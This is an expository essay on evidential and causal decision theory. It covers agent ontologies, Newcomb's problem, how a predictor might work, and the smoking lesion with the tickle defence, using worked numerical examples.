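# The ontological assumptions of evidential and causal decision theory and their treatment of counterfactuals

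## Evidential and causal choice by an agent that is part of the world

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its acts will lead to. The usual rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. The agent gives each possible outcome a utility, a number for how much it values that outcome. An act's expected utility is the sum of these utilities, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) are versions of this rule that differ only in the probabilities they use.

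Those probabilities have to depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who decides not to study because studying is wasted effort if he will pass the exam and also if he will fail. He has ignored that studying makes passing more likely. He needs the probability of passing if he studies, which EDT and CDT interpret differently. EDT uses the ordinary conditional probability of passing, given the information that he studies, while CDT uses the probability of passing as a result of his studying. The two probabilities are the same for the student, but they can differ in other cases. When a coin of unknown bias lands heads, a second head becomes more probable, although the first toss has no effect on the second.

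Philosophers began to treat evidential and causal decision theory as rivals in the 1970s, after Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already acted on a forecast of the agent's choice. A physical agent's choices have causes, and other things in the world may share those causes. Some of these things may forecast the choice or be copies of the agent. What the agent should hold fixed when it imagines choosing differently then depends on its agent ontology, the assumption about what kind of thing the deciding agent is.

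### The agent outside its environment

In a dualistic model the agent stands outside its environment and touches it only through its acts. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, point out that this is accurate for a program that plays chess: the program affects the game only by moving, and the game holds no other information about the program. For each act a, such a model supplies a probability distribution Pₐ over outcomes e. The rule that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage is to choose the act that maximises

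Σₑ Pₐ(e) u(e),

where u(e) is the utility of outcome e and the sum runs over all outcomes.

Pₐ(e) comes from a separate distribution for each act, so it is not a conditional probability, which would need one distribution covering acts and outcomes together. Savage's rule does not specify where these probabilities come from. Their source usually does not matter, and Savage's 1954 treatment covers only problems in which the agent's options do not affect the probabilities of the states of the world, where EDT and CDT always give the same recommendations.

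Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) went beyond that restriction. It put acts into the same probability distribution as everything else and evaluated each act using probabilities conditional on it. In *Decision Theory*, Titelbaum presents this as an improvement on Savage because it applies when states depend probabilistically on acts. Jeffrey's theory is the original form of EDT and does not use causal relations. In *Causal decision theory* (1981), David Lewis called it simple, elegant and economical, but argued that it needs the causal distinctions it leaves out.

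### The agent inside its environment

In a physicalistic model the agent is part of the environment, so its acts have causes there. Everitt and colleagues reduce this to three variables: a hidden state s, an act a and an outcome e. The hidden state consists of facts that the agent cannot observe when it decides, including facts about its own make-up, and these facts may influence both what it does and what happens to it. Arrows run from s to a, from s to e, and from a to e. The probability of any combination of the three is then

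P(s, a, e) = P(s) P(a | s) P(e | s, a).

The first factor is the probability of the hidden state, the second is the probability of the act given that state, and the third is the probability of the outcome given both. The second factor has no counterpart in Savage's picture. Including it makes an act both a means of changing the world and evidence of how the world already was. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, looking at cat pictures online may be both a means of procrastinating and evidence of bad air in the room.

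No Pₐ appears in this model, so anyone who wants to use Savage's rule has to construct one. One way is to condition on the act. Summing the joint probability over the hidden states and dividing by P(a) gives P(e | a). By Bayes' theorem P(s) P(a | s) / P(a) is P(s | a), and so

EDT: P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) P(s | a).

The other way is to intervene. An intervention, written do(a), sets the act to a value and deletes the factor P(a | s), which carried the influence of the hidden state on the act. What remains is P(s) P(e | s, a), and summing over the hidden states gives

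CDT: P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) P(s).

Each theory weights the utilities of outcomes by probabilities and picks the act with the highest total. The formulas differ only in that evidential theory uses P(s | a), the probability of the hidden state s given the act a, where causal theory uses P(s). Causal theorists say that an act under my control should not change my opinion about things it cannot affect, so P(s) is the right weight. Evidential theorists reply that if the act is more likely in some hidden states than in others, I learn something about the state by learning of the act, whether or not one influences the other.

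Invented numbers for the cat pictures example illustrate how much that term matters. Suppose stale air gives the agent a headache worth −10, whatever the agent does, and browsing is worth 2. People browse more in stale air.

| | Air stale (probability 0.4) | Air fresh (probability 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of browsing | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Utility of browsing | −8 | 2 |
| Utility of working | −10 | 0 |

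The overall probability of browsing is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6. Bayes' theorem then puts the probability of stale air at 0.36/0.6 = 0.6 given browsing, and at 0.04/0.4 = 0.1 given working. EDT uses these two figures:

- browsing: 0.6 × (−8) + 0.4 × 2 = −4
- working: 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 0 = −1

CDT leaves the probability of stale air at 0.4 for both acts:

- browsing: 0.4 × (−8) + 0.6 × 2 = −2
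- working: 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × 0 = −4

So EDT recommends working and CDT recommends browsing. With two hidden states s₁ and s₂, and U(a, s) for the expected utility of act a in state s, the gap between the two scores of an act is

EDT score − CDT score = [P(s₁ | a) − P(s₁)] × [U(a, s₁) − U(a, s₂)].

The product is 0.2 × (−10) = −2 for browsing and −0.3 × (−10) = 3 for working. It is zero if either bracket is zero. If people browsed equally often in stale and fresh air, the act would be no evidence about the air, and the first bracket would be zero. If stale air were harmless, browsing would still be evidence of it, but the agent would have no reason to care, and the second bracket would be zero. The scores therefore differ exactly when the act is evidence about a state that it does not cause and that matters to utility, although with more than two states several such differences can cancel.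 The two theories can give the same advice even when their scores differ. With these payoffs, EDT recommends working only if the probability of stale air is more than 0.2 higher given browsing than given working.

What an act does not cause depends on the causal arrows, and the probabilities alone do not determine where those go. Suppose the numbers in the example stay the same, but browsing makes the air stale because people absorbed in cat pictures forget to open the window. Stale air still has probability 0.6 after browsing and 0.1 after working, but it is now an effect of the act and belongs to the outcome e instead of the hidden state s. CDT's scores become −4 and −1, matching EDT's unchanged scores, so both theories recommend working.

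CDT therefore needs a fact about the world that EDT does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, EDT makes the weaker metaphysical assumptions, and Jeffrey preferred to leave causation out for parsimony. CDT's extra requirement also creates a practical problem. Whoever models a decision has to choose which uncertainties belong to the hidden state and which count as chance in the environment. Everitt and colleagues note that moving uncertainty from one to the other can change CDT's recommendation but not EDT's, and they know of no general principle for making this choice.

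EDT requires an agent to assign probabilities to its own acts, because it can condition on an act only if that act has a probability above zero. The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that deliberation crowds out prediction, so an agent that is still making up its mind has no degree of belief about what it will choose. On his view, both EDT and CDT, along with Newcomb's problem, start from a mistake. James Joyce answered that CDT can do without such probabilities, since P(a) drops out of its formula, and that a deliberating agent may have them anyway. He argued that the usual way of measuring probabilities fails here. Betting odds reveal an agent's probabilities for most events, but a bet on its own act gives the agent a reason to perform that act. Joyce's reply seems enough to keep the physicalistic model viable, though EDT still requires that no act have probability zero.

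### Three versions of the causal "if"

Intervention is the most recent of three standard ways to make CDT's "if" precise. The oldest uses counterfactual conditionals, sentences of the form "if I did A, O would result". Robert Stalnaker had analysed such a sentence as true when O holds in the nearest possible world where A does, that is, the world most like the actual one apart from what A requires. In a letter to Lewis in 1972 he proposed putting the probabilities of these conditionals into the formula for expected utility. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, worked the proposal out in public. With A □→ O for "if I did A, O would result", their rule is to maximise

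U(A) = Σₒ P(A □→ O) V(O),

where V(O) is the value of outcome O. They contrasted this quantity with a second one, computed from conditional probabilities, which measures how welcome the news of the act would be.

In the first version of the cat-picture case, browsing does not change the air, so "If I browsed, the air would be stale" is true exactly when the air is stale. Its probability is 0.4, and the score of browsing is −2, as before. This works only if the agent does not backtrack, that is, does not read "had I acted otherwise" as implying that the past would have been different too. Someone at the edge of a cliff who backtracks could reason that he would jump only if he had put on a parachute, so jumping would be safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a case like this to show why deliberation should avoid backtracking.

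Gibbard and Harper's formula assumes that each act has one definite outcome that would have followed from it. Chancy events cast doubt on this assumption. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow imagines an offer to pay $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. Perhaps it is true neither that you would lose $99 if you bet nor that you would lose $100, since nothing settles how a coin you never bet on would have landed. Both conditionals then have probability zero, so the formula gives the bet a value of zero and the theory permits you to take it.

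Lewis's version avoids this. A dependency hypothesis is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its present acts. The agent does not know which one is true, so it averages over all of them:

U(A) = Σₖ P(K) V(A & K).

The cat-picture case needs only two dependency hypotheses: the agent will have a headache whichever act it chooses (probability 0.4), or it will have none either way (probability 0.6). The scores are again −2 and −4. For the coin, Lewis lets a dependency hypothesis specify what the *chances* of the outcomes would be under each act. If the coin is fair, taking the bet scores −99.5. Brian Skyrms reached nearly the same formula by averaging over the factors outside the agent's influence. He wanted to keep counterfactuals out of the foundations because he thought them ambiguous.

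The formula works only if the cells K are dependency hypotheses. If an agent instead divided the possibilities by how well things turn out for it, every act would receive the same score, because each cell would already fix the utility and the weights P(K) do not vary with the act. So the agent needs a view about what depends on its acts before it can use the formula.

Judea Pearl's causal models encode that view in a graph. Each variable has a probability distribution given its direct causes, and the joint distribution is the product of these. An intervention fixes a variable's value and removes that variable's factor from the product, leaving the other factors unchanged. Intervening on the act in the three-variable model gives the CDT formula derived above, which has the form of Lewis's average with hidden states in place of dependency hypotheses. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour explained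 in 1994 how an act can count as an intervention of this kind. Christopher Hitchcock holds that a deliberating agent should pretend that its act is free of causal influence. Deleting P(a | s) expresses this pretence formally, so during the calculation the agent is treated as outside the world, as in Savage's picture.

Lewis thought the differences between causal theories mattered very little, writing that causal theorists "differ mainly in matters of emphasis and formulation". Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Letters from Long Ago*, recalls finding this too ecumenical. Gallow's comparison largely supports Lewis for ordinary problems. If each act has a definite outcome that would follow it, and outcomes settle everything the agent values, then Gibbard and Harper's formula and Lewis's give the same number. So does a more general formula from Howard Sobel and Joyce, which allows even the chances to be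 indeterminate. But Gallow also notes a difference in what "if" means. Lewis used English counterfactuals on their standard reading, while Skyrms and the interventionists stipulate that everything outside the act's influence stays fixed, even where ordinary English might not work that way. One would expect this difference to matter for an agent whose acts have complete causes in the past.

### Determinism, and what the agent is

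Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, settles everything that happens later. Let H be the state of the world long before the agent existed and L the laws. If determinism is true and the agent browses, then H and L together entail that it browses. To suppose that it works instead, the agent must suppose that H, L or both were different. It can backtrack and let the past be different, or it can keep the past fixed and suppose a miracle, a small violation of the actual laws that lets a different act follow. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, takes the standard reading of counterfactuals to keep the past fixed and reject backtracking, so under determinism it requires a miracle.

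The same difficulty arises in the three-variable model when the hidden state is detailed enough to determine the act, so that P(a | s) is always 0 or 1. EDT can still evaluate the act of working, because conditioning on it gives weight zero to every state in which the agent would have browsed. CDT keeps those states at their full weight P(s), so it needs P(e | s, a) for combinations of state and act that cannot occur. Conditional probability does not define that number, so it has to come from either the causal graph or a judgement about what would have happened. Everitt and colleagues exclude this case by requiring every act to have some probability in every hidden state. Sandgren and Williamson (2020) address it directly in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, because CDT seems to go badly wrong in some deterministic cases, yet rational agents face choices even when they take determinism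 seriously.

So far "the agent" has meant one particular physical object making one choice, here and now. This is the physicalist agent ontology. On this view, an exact copy of the agent in another room is a second agent, and the first agent's choice may be evidence about the copy but has no effect on it.

In the algorithmic agent ontology, the agent is a computation that may run in several places at once. Supposing that the agent chooses differently therefore means supposing that the computation produces a different output everywhere it runs.

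*Can subjunctive dependence emerge from a simplicity prior* contrasts two ways to model physical systems that compute the same function. An algorithmic model stores the function once, while a physicalist model represents it separately in each system. Scott Garrabrant drew this distinction in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation with Abram Demski, Joe Carlsmith and others. He treats it as independent of the choice between EDT and CDT, so either rule can be combined with either ontology, and he suspects that most decision theorists have never considered the algorithmic option.

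If an agent plays against a program with its own source code, the two choices match as a matter of logic. The three-variable model leaves out this link because it is not causal. Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither EDT nor CDT, as they formalise them, is fully physicalistic, because the agent's model of its environment still does not contain the agent itself.

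## Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem that bears his name. Robert Nozick heard it from a friend of Newcomb's in 1963 and published it in 1969. In the problem, two boxes stand in front of you. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the second. A being has already predicted your choice. It put the million in the second box if it expected you to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected you to take both. You know all this, and you also know that the being has often correctly predicted your choices and other people's. As far as you know, it has never been wrong about yours.

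Nozick asked only for "enormous confidence" in the being and gave no figure for its accuracy. He added that it leaves the box empty if it predicts you will choose at random, for instance by flipping a coin. Later versions usually state how reliable the predictor is. They also tend to make the box with the $1,000 transparent and the other opaque, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008) do in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*.

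Nozick found that people split almost evenly between one-boxing (taking only the opaque box) and two-boxing (taking both), and that many on each side thought the other half was "just being silly". In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 31% of 1,071 philosophers favoured one box and 39% favoured two, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. Among the 48 decision theorists, 21% favoured one box and 73% favoured two.

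### What each theory recommends

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. This figure has to hold separately for people who take one box and for people who take both. If 99 people in every 100 took both boxes, a predictor that always forecast two-boxing would be right 99% of the time, but nobody's choice would be evidence about the opaque box. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, adds that nothing you know about yourself must change the figure. A philosophy student who knows that the predictor forecasts two-boxing for every philosophy student can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes.

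With these conditions in place, EDT conditions on each act:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

CDT uses the same probability for both acts, because neither act affects what is in the box. Let p be the agent's probability that the box is full:

- one box: $1,000,000p
- both boxes: $1,001,000p + $1,000(1 − p) = $1,000,000p + $1,000

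Two boxes are worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so a causal theorist can recommend them without knowing p or the predictor's accuracy.

EDT's recommendation depends on the predictor's accuracy, but it favors one-boxing even when that accuracy is only slightly better than chance. Let x be the probability of a full box given one-boxing, and y its probability given two-boxing. EDT recommends one box when $1,000,000x > $1,000,000y + $1,000, that is, when x − y > 0.001. If the predictor has the same accuracy R for both choices, then x = R and y = 1 − R, so the condition becomes 2R − 1 > 0.001, or R > 0.5005.

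Nozick presumed that at 60% accuracy each of us would take both boxes. EDT recommends taking one, since the expected value is $600,000 for one box and $401,000 for two. Neal thinks Nozick was wrong about what people would do. He gives a harder case for evidential theorists, in which the predictor correctly predicts only 20% of one-boxers but 90% of two-boxers. One-boxing still raises the probability of a full box from 0.1 to 0.2, so EDT recommends it. An agent who follows this recommendation gives up a guaranteed $1,000 despite a 0.8 probability that the opaque box is empty.

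### What the predictor reads

A dualistic model cannot represent this problem well, because the environment contains nothing for a predictor to examine before the agent acts. One could still write down a distribution Pₐ for each act, as Savage's rule requires. But the whole dispute is about whether the box should be more likely to be full under one-boxing than under two-boxing, and the model would not determine this.

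A physical agent exists before it chooses, and it is then already in some state that will help to produce the choice. In Neal's version the agent first spends time in an examination room, where the predictor may measure its body and brain and look into its history. The predictor then fills the box or leaves it empty, and only afterwards does the agent sit down to deliberate. The prediction is accurate because the predictor has picked up on a disposition that later leads to the act. Nozick noted in 1969 that the agent's earlier state partly explains both the act and the contents of the box. It is their common cause:

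```
disposition ────→ prediction ────→ contents of opaque box
     │                                       │
     ↓                                       ↓
   choice ──────────────────────────────→ payoff
```

In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) explain why the disposition has to appear in the graph. A direct arrow from choice to prediction could reproduce the probabilities, but it would misrepresent the causation because the prediction comes first. An arrow from prediction to choice would also be wrong, since changing the prediction would not change what the agent does.

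Intervening on the act removes the arrow from disposition to act but leaves the arrow from disposition to prediction. Under CDT, the prediction therefore keeps its original probability whichever act the agent considers. Under EDT, the act is evidence of the disposition, and therefore of the prediction.

Suppose half of all people have a one-boxing disposition, everyone acts on their disposition, and the predictor reads it correctly 99% of the time. Conditional on one-boxing, the probability of a full box is 0.99. Under an intervention, that probability is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5 for either act, so the expected payoff under CDT is $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking two.

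MacDermott and colleagues describe how one could measure each quantity. For EDT, it is enough to observe similar agents facing the problem and record their choices and payoffs. For CDT, one would need a randomised trial in which an outsider tells each agent what to take and the predictor cannot foresee the instruction. In that trial, agents told to take one box would find the million no more often than agents told to take both. An evidential theorist can accept this result and still deny its relevance, because nobody assigns the agent's choice at random in the actual problem.

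Functional decision theory (FDT) tells an agent to choose the output it would want every instance of its decision procedure to give. MacDermott and colleagues represent this as an intervention on the agent's decision rule rather than on its choice. The intervention leaves the arrows from the rule to the choice and to the prediction intact, so changing the rule also changes the prediction, and FDT recommends taking one box.

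### Keeping the box or keeping the laws

In the numerical example, disposition determines choice, so a one-boxer who wonders what would have happened if he had taken both boxes is supposing something that his own state rules out. In *Decisions*, Chris Leong traces much of the confusion about counterfactuals to this point. In what he calls our naive ontology, nothing determines our choices before we make them, and the past and present are the same whichever choice we make. Science suggests, however, that each brain state at the moment of decision leads to only one choice. These claims conflict because two different choices would require two different brain states, and our brain state is part of the present, which the naive ontology holds fixed.

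Leong replaces the idea that choices are open in this sense with a deterministic ontology, in which only one choice was ever possible. Comparing options then means constructing a history that does not happen. There are two ways to do this for a person who in fact takes one box and finds the million.

One way is to keep the box as it is. The person's brain is in the state that leads to one-boxing, the predictor has read that state and put in the million, and the person takes both boxes anyway. This history requires a miracle, a violation of the laws of nature, at the moment of choice. Leong thinks such histories are useful for most decisions, because the mismatch between brain state and act usually doesn't affect the payoff. In Newcomb's problem, the mismatch changes the payoff by a million dollars.

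The alternative is to keep the laws and extend the change into the past. If the person takes both boxes, their brain was in a different state just before, and their disposition was different when the predictor examined it. The predictor therefore forecast two-boxing and left the opaque box empty. With a perfect predictor, this gives two consistent histories, worth $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, and Leong recommends choosing the one with the higher utility. If the predictor misreads 1% of dispositions, the disposition no longer settles the prediction. Averaging over the possible misreadings then gives $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as EDT.

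Leong sees no obvious way of carrying only some of the consequences back into the past. He argues that an agent who changes any of the past loses the advantage of keeping it fixed, and may as well change everything that consistency requires. He models the decision as an external agent choosing between two histories from outside both. This reintroduces the dualistic model at the level of the external agent, who, Leong admits, still has the naive kind of free choice. He considers this harmless because the predictor forecasts the person inside the history, while the external agent's choice comes neither before nor after the forecast.

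Carrying the change backwards makes the two options harder to compare. If both histories share the same past, any difference in outcome is due to the choice, but if their pasts differ, the one-boxer has a full box to take and the two-boxer an empty one. Leong is unsure whether comparing them is then fair. He once thought he had established the case for one-boxing by showing that it does not require backward causation, but he later decided that he also had to explain why consistency should take priority over comparability. He worries that justifying consistency by the problem's stipulation that prediction and choice match would make counterfactuals a matter of social convention, which might describe how people reason but not how they ought to.

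His doubt seems justified. A causal theorist can fully accept determinism and still hold that a decision is about what to do with the boxes as they are. The theorist can then use an inconsistent history simply to calculate the value of the extra box, and the result, $1,000, is correct. Under determinism, the histories being compared cannot all be consistent and share the same past, but determinism does not settle which requirement to give up.

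### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Evidential theorists have an argument for one-boxing that doesn't rely on counterfactuals, known as "Why ain'cha rich?" One-boxers nearly always leave with a million dollars, while two-boxers nearly always leave with a thousand. In Arif Ahmed and Huw Price's 2012 version of the argument, one-boxing has the higher average return and everyone can see this in advance, so CDT commits anyone facing the problem to the option that foreseeably does worse.

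Take 200 people, half of whom choose each option, and a predictor that is right about 99 in each half:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 one-boxers | 99 people get $1,000,000 | 1 person gets $0 | $990,000 |
| 100 two-boxers | 1 person gets $1,001,000 | 99 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

The causalist reply, which goes back to Gibbard and Harper, is that the predictor rewards people for irrationality it has foreseen, so it is unsurprising that the irrational end up richer. In a dialogue in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer named Chloe protests to a one-boxer that "you had more money in front of you!" As the table shows, among people with a full box, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more than those who take one, and the same is true among people with an empty box. One-boxers do better on average only because nearly all the full boxes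 went to them.

Causal theorists have a taunt of their own, that every one-boxer could have done better. Nozick imagined a friend who can see into the opaque box and who, whatever she sees, will hope that you take both. Ahmed answers that seeing the contents changes the problem. Your choice is a symptom of the box's contents before you know what they are, but not afterwards, so what is right for someone who knows may be wrong for you. An evidential theorist can consistently say this, but it will not persuade anyone who denies that symptoms are a reason to act.

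David Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, considered whether a predictor could instead reward people in advance for choices that EDT counts as irrational. He concluded that it could not, because once people are convinced that the predictor rewards a certain choice, making that choice is good news, and EDT recommends it. Evidential theorists may regard this immunity as a merit of their theory, but to causal theorists it only confirms that EDT recommends pursuing good news.

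In *Richness and rationality*, Bales (2018) defends Lewis's view that the argument does not resolve the debate. This seems right, because each side's comparison already depends on its own answer to what should stay the same when the agent supposes a different choice. Comparing all one-boxers with all two-boxers lets the contents of the box vary with the choice, while comparing only people with the same contents holds them fixed.

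### How a predictor could work

Neal tries to get past this deadlock in his August 2026 paper by asking how anyone could actually make such predictions. He concludes that CDT always gives the right answer, but that the answer depends on the prediction method. He argues that you should take both boxes if the predictor relies on statistics about people like you, and one box if it simulates your thoughts.

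A statistical predictor sorts people into categories, for instance by birthplace, height, brain volume and whether they have taken a philosophy course. Its forecasts depend on how often people in each category take one box. Neal suggests estimating these rates by deceiving a sample of people into believing that they face a working predictor and observing their choices. In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the remaining 20% to a category in which 55% do. Forecasting the majority choice in each category would correctly predict 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. The predictor can equalize these rates at 77% by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one.

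A 1992 experiment suggests that this is feasible. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 participants that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and 65% of them took one box. The program did not exist, but they later found a simple rule that, applied to those answers, would have been right about 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers. They tested the rule on the same 40 people they had used to find it, so its accuracy for other people would probably be lower, but EDT recommends one-boxing at any accuracy above 50.05%.

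The agent's knowledge matters more. An agent who knows their category and how the predictor treats it learns nothing further about the box from their own choice, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both. Neal proves that an agent who does not know their category should use the predictor's overall accuracy as the probability. In intermediate cases, the right probability is usually close to that accuracy. For a predictor with 70% accuracy and two categories containing 80% and 20% of people, he calculates that an agent who knows their category, but not how its members tend to choose, should put the accuracy at about 72% in the larger category and 63% in the smaller. Both figures are high enough for EDT to recommend one box, so it can conflict with CDT even when the predictor is realistic.

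To argue for two boxes in such cases, Neal introduces an impersonal version of the problem. The predictor makes the same forecast for everyone, according to what most people in the population do. Suppose you know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, think these equally likely, and consider yourself typical. If you take one box, Bayes' theorem makes the probability that most people do so

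0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

EDT therefore values taking one box at $800,000 and taking two at $201,000. Yet either everyone's opaque box is full or everyone's is empty, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. The objection that two-boxers end up poorer does not apply here. Neal thinks the ordinary problem with a statistical predictor differs from this case only in having more categories and more obscure common causes. He suspects that this obscurity is why people are tempted to take one box.

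The impersonal case is a good test of why someone finds one-boxing persuasive. Someone persuaded mainly by the fact that actual one-boxers get rich has no reason to take one box there. A committed evidential theorist still does, because the choice is still evidence that the box is full. Neal's only objection to that position is the intuition that such evidence is the wrong kind of reason.

He argues that near-perfect accuracy would require something else, a detailed simulation of the person's thoughts. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that a mind consists in what its parts do and not in what they are made of. The simulation would then be conscious, and you could not tell whether you were the simulation or the real person. If you are real, taking one box costs $1,000. If you are simulated, it causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. With equal probabilities, the causal advantage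 of one box is

0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500,

so CDT recommends one box as well. This does not require the algorithmic agent ontology. "You" are still one particular thing with one set of effects, and you are merely uncertain which thing you are. The result does depend on the simulated person caring what the real one receives. Neal finds it bizarre to suppose otherwise, but he accepts that CDT would recommend both boxes to someone who did not care.

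If Neal is right, the 99.99% predictor that makes one-boxing so attractive is no evidence against CDT. He also thinks his argument leaves little need for FDT. FDT may recommend two boxes with a statistical predictor, since it does not run anyone's decision procedure, and CDT already recommends one box with a simulating predictor. The argument is weakest for predictors that fit neither description. Neal admits that it is hard to say whether a model of a person could be too accurate to count as statistics and still not be conscious. Leong mentions a case that may fit, in which the contestant is a computer program and the predictor has its source code. The predictor might work out the program's choice by analysing the code, without creating anything that could wonder whether it was the real contestant. Neal sets artificial contestants aside as a different problem and leaves open whether they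 should decide as humans do.

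## The smoking lesion

Philosophers disagree about what to do in Newcomb's problem, so EDT's advice there does not clearly count against it. Causal theorists have therefore looked for cases in which EDT gives advice that almost everyone rejects. In the best-known case, a lesion causes lung cancer and also, by a separate route, an urge to smoke. Smokers get cancer more often than other people, but smoking does them no harm. You know all this, slightly prefer to smoke, and strongly prefer not to get cancer.

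The idea comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher, who suggested in the 1950s that a gene might explain why smokers get lung cancer. In his dissertation *Rational Decision Theory* (1983), Brad Armendt counted "Fisher's smoking gene problem" among the well-known counterexamples to theories like Jeffrey's.

Take an invented population of 1,000 people. The lesion is present in 200 of them, all of whom get cancer, and nobody else does.

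| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Urge, lesion | 128 | 32 |
| Urge, no lesion | 32 | 8 |
| No urge, lesion | 2 | 38 |
| No urge, no lesion | 38 | 722 |

Of the 200 smokers, 130 have the lesion, a share of 0.65. Of the 800 non-smokers, 70 have it, a share of 0.0875. Let smoking be worth 5 to the agent, with or without the urge, and cancer −100. EDT uses the two shares:

- smoking: 5 − 0.65 × 100 = −60
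- not smoking: −0.0875 × 100 = −8.75

CDT uses the overall share of 0.2 for both acts:

- smoking: 5 − 0.2 × 100 = −15
- not smoking: −0.2 × 100 = −20

EDT recommends giving up a harmless pleasure to avoid evidence of a disease that the agent either will or will not get anyway.

Everitt and colleagues find the story confusing because everyone now knows that smoking causes cancer. They prefer a variant with a parasite that makes its hosts ill and also attracts them to cats. The agent must decide whether to pet a kitten. In their example, half of all agents carry the parasite, which reduces their utility by 10, and petting adds 1. Carriers pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy agents with probability 0.2. The expected utilities of petting and refraining are −7 and −2 under EDT, and −4 and −5 under CDT.

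### The tickle defence

The usual evidential reply is that the lesion presumably gets people to smoke by giving them an urge, and people can generally tell whether they have an urge. An agent that has noticed the urge should use the figures for people who share it rather than those for the whole population.

In the table, 160 people with the urge smoke, and 128 of them have the lesion. Another 40 people with the urge don't smoke, and 32 of them have the lesion. The share is 0.8 in both groups. Among people without the urge it is 0.05, again for smokers and non-smokers alike. The urge therefore *screens off* the act from the lesion: once the agent knows whether it has the urge, its act provides no further evidence about the lesion. EDT's scores become

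- with the urge: −75 for smoking, −80 for not smoking
- without the urge: 0 for smoking, −5 for not smoking

Smoking now has an expected utility 5 higher than not smoking in either case, as in CDT. Feeling the urge is bad news, but the agent already knows this when it chooses.

The name comes from an imaginary tickle in the little finger that tells an agent in Newcomb's problem whether the million is in the box. Real problems may not supply anything so convenient. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a sophisticated agent always has a substitute, a "metatickle", which is a proposition describing its own beliefs and desires. A rational agent's beliefs and desires determine what it does, so a common cause can influence its act only through them. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, puts the argument in symbols. Let C be the common cause, A the act and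 T the metatickle. Then

P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & ¬C).

Given T, the act is independent of the common cause. Independence runs both ways, so the common cause is also independent of the act. If C is the only link between the act and the bad state S, it follows that

P(S | A & T) = P(S | T),

and EDT agrees with CDT. The argument needs one more premise, that the lesion does not alter the agent's decision rule. Eells thought that a rational agent would regard any such influence as insignificant beside its training and whatever else made it rational.

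Richard Jeffrey's version does not rely on common causes. He held that an agent acts on the probabilities and desirabilities it has at the end of deliberation, when it already knows what it prefers. It should therefore judge its options by the news value it expects them to have once it has decided. By then the agent has learned from its decision nearly everything the act could reveal.

### Causes the agent cannot notice

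Both versions require the agent to have a lot of self-knowledge. Wolfgang Schwarz examines these requirements in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Bas van Fraassen had proposed a gene that affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking, so that no desire would screen off the act from the gene. Ahmed replies, and Schwarz agrees, that someone in this position chooses between not smoking and *trying* to smoke, and that trying is no evidence of the gene.

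Schwarz is more worried about desires that the agent does not know it has. Ahmed suggests that an agent needs to know its beliefs and desires to apply a decision theory. Schwarz answers that decision theory requires only that the agent's act maximise expected utility relative to its actual beliefs and desires. An agent could do that consistently while knowing nothing about them.

Ahmed also suggests that deliberation would reveal a hidden desire, since someone who decides to smoke becomes confident that they will smoke and can infer the desire from that. Schwarz objects that this information comes too late. While the agent is only fairly confident, smoking is still bad news. Once the agent is certain, smoking brings no news, but not smoking then has probability zero, so EDT cannot evaluate it.

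Schwarz adds details to the story to show that the problem can arise for a rational agent. The gene produces a desire so strong that its carriers would rather smoke and have cancer than avoid both. Everyone who has the gene smokes. You lack it, but you do not know this, and you have only a slight preference for smoking. If you abstain, you can be confident that you don't have the gene, so under EDT you should abstain. Schwarz is not fully convinced that the case is coherent, but he sees nothing wrong with it.

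This difficulty is more serious for an agent in the physicalistic model, because the hidden state s includes facts about the agent's own make-up. When the agent notices an urge t, one of these facts is no longer hidden. The tickle defence then works if nothing that remains hidden influences the act, that is, if P(a | s, t) = P(a | t). A parasite that increased its host's desire for cats might satisfy this condition, but one that moved the host's hand towards the kitten, or interfered with the host's reasoning without the host noticing, would not.

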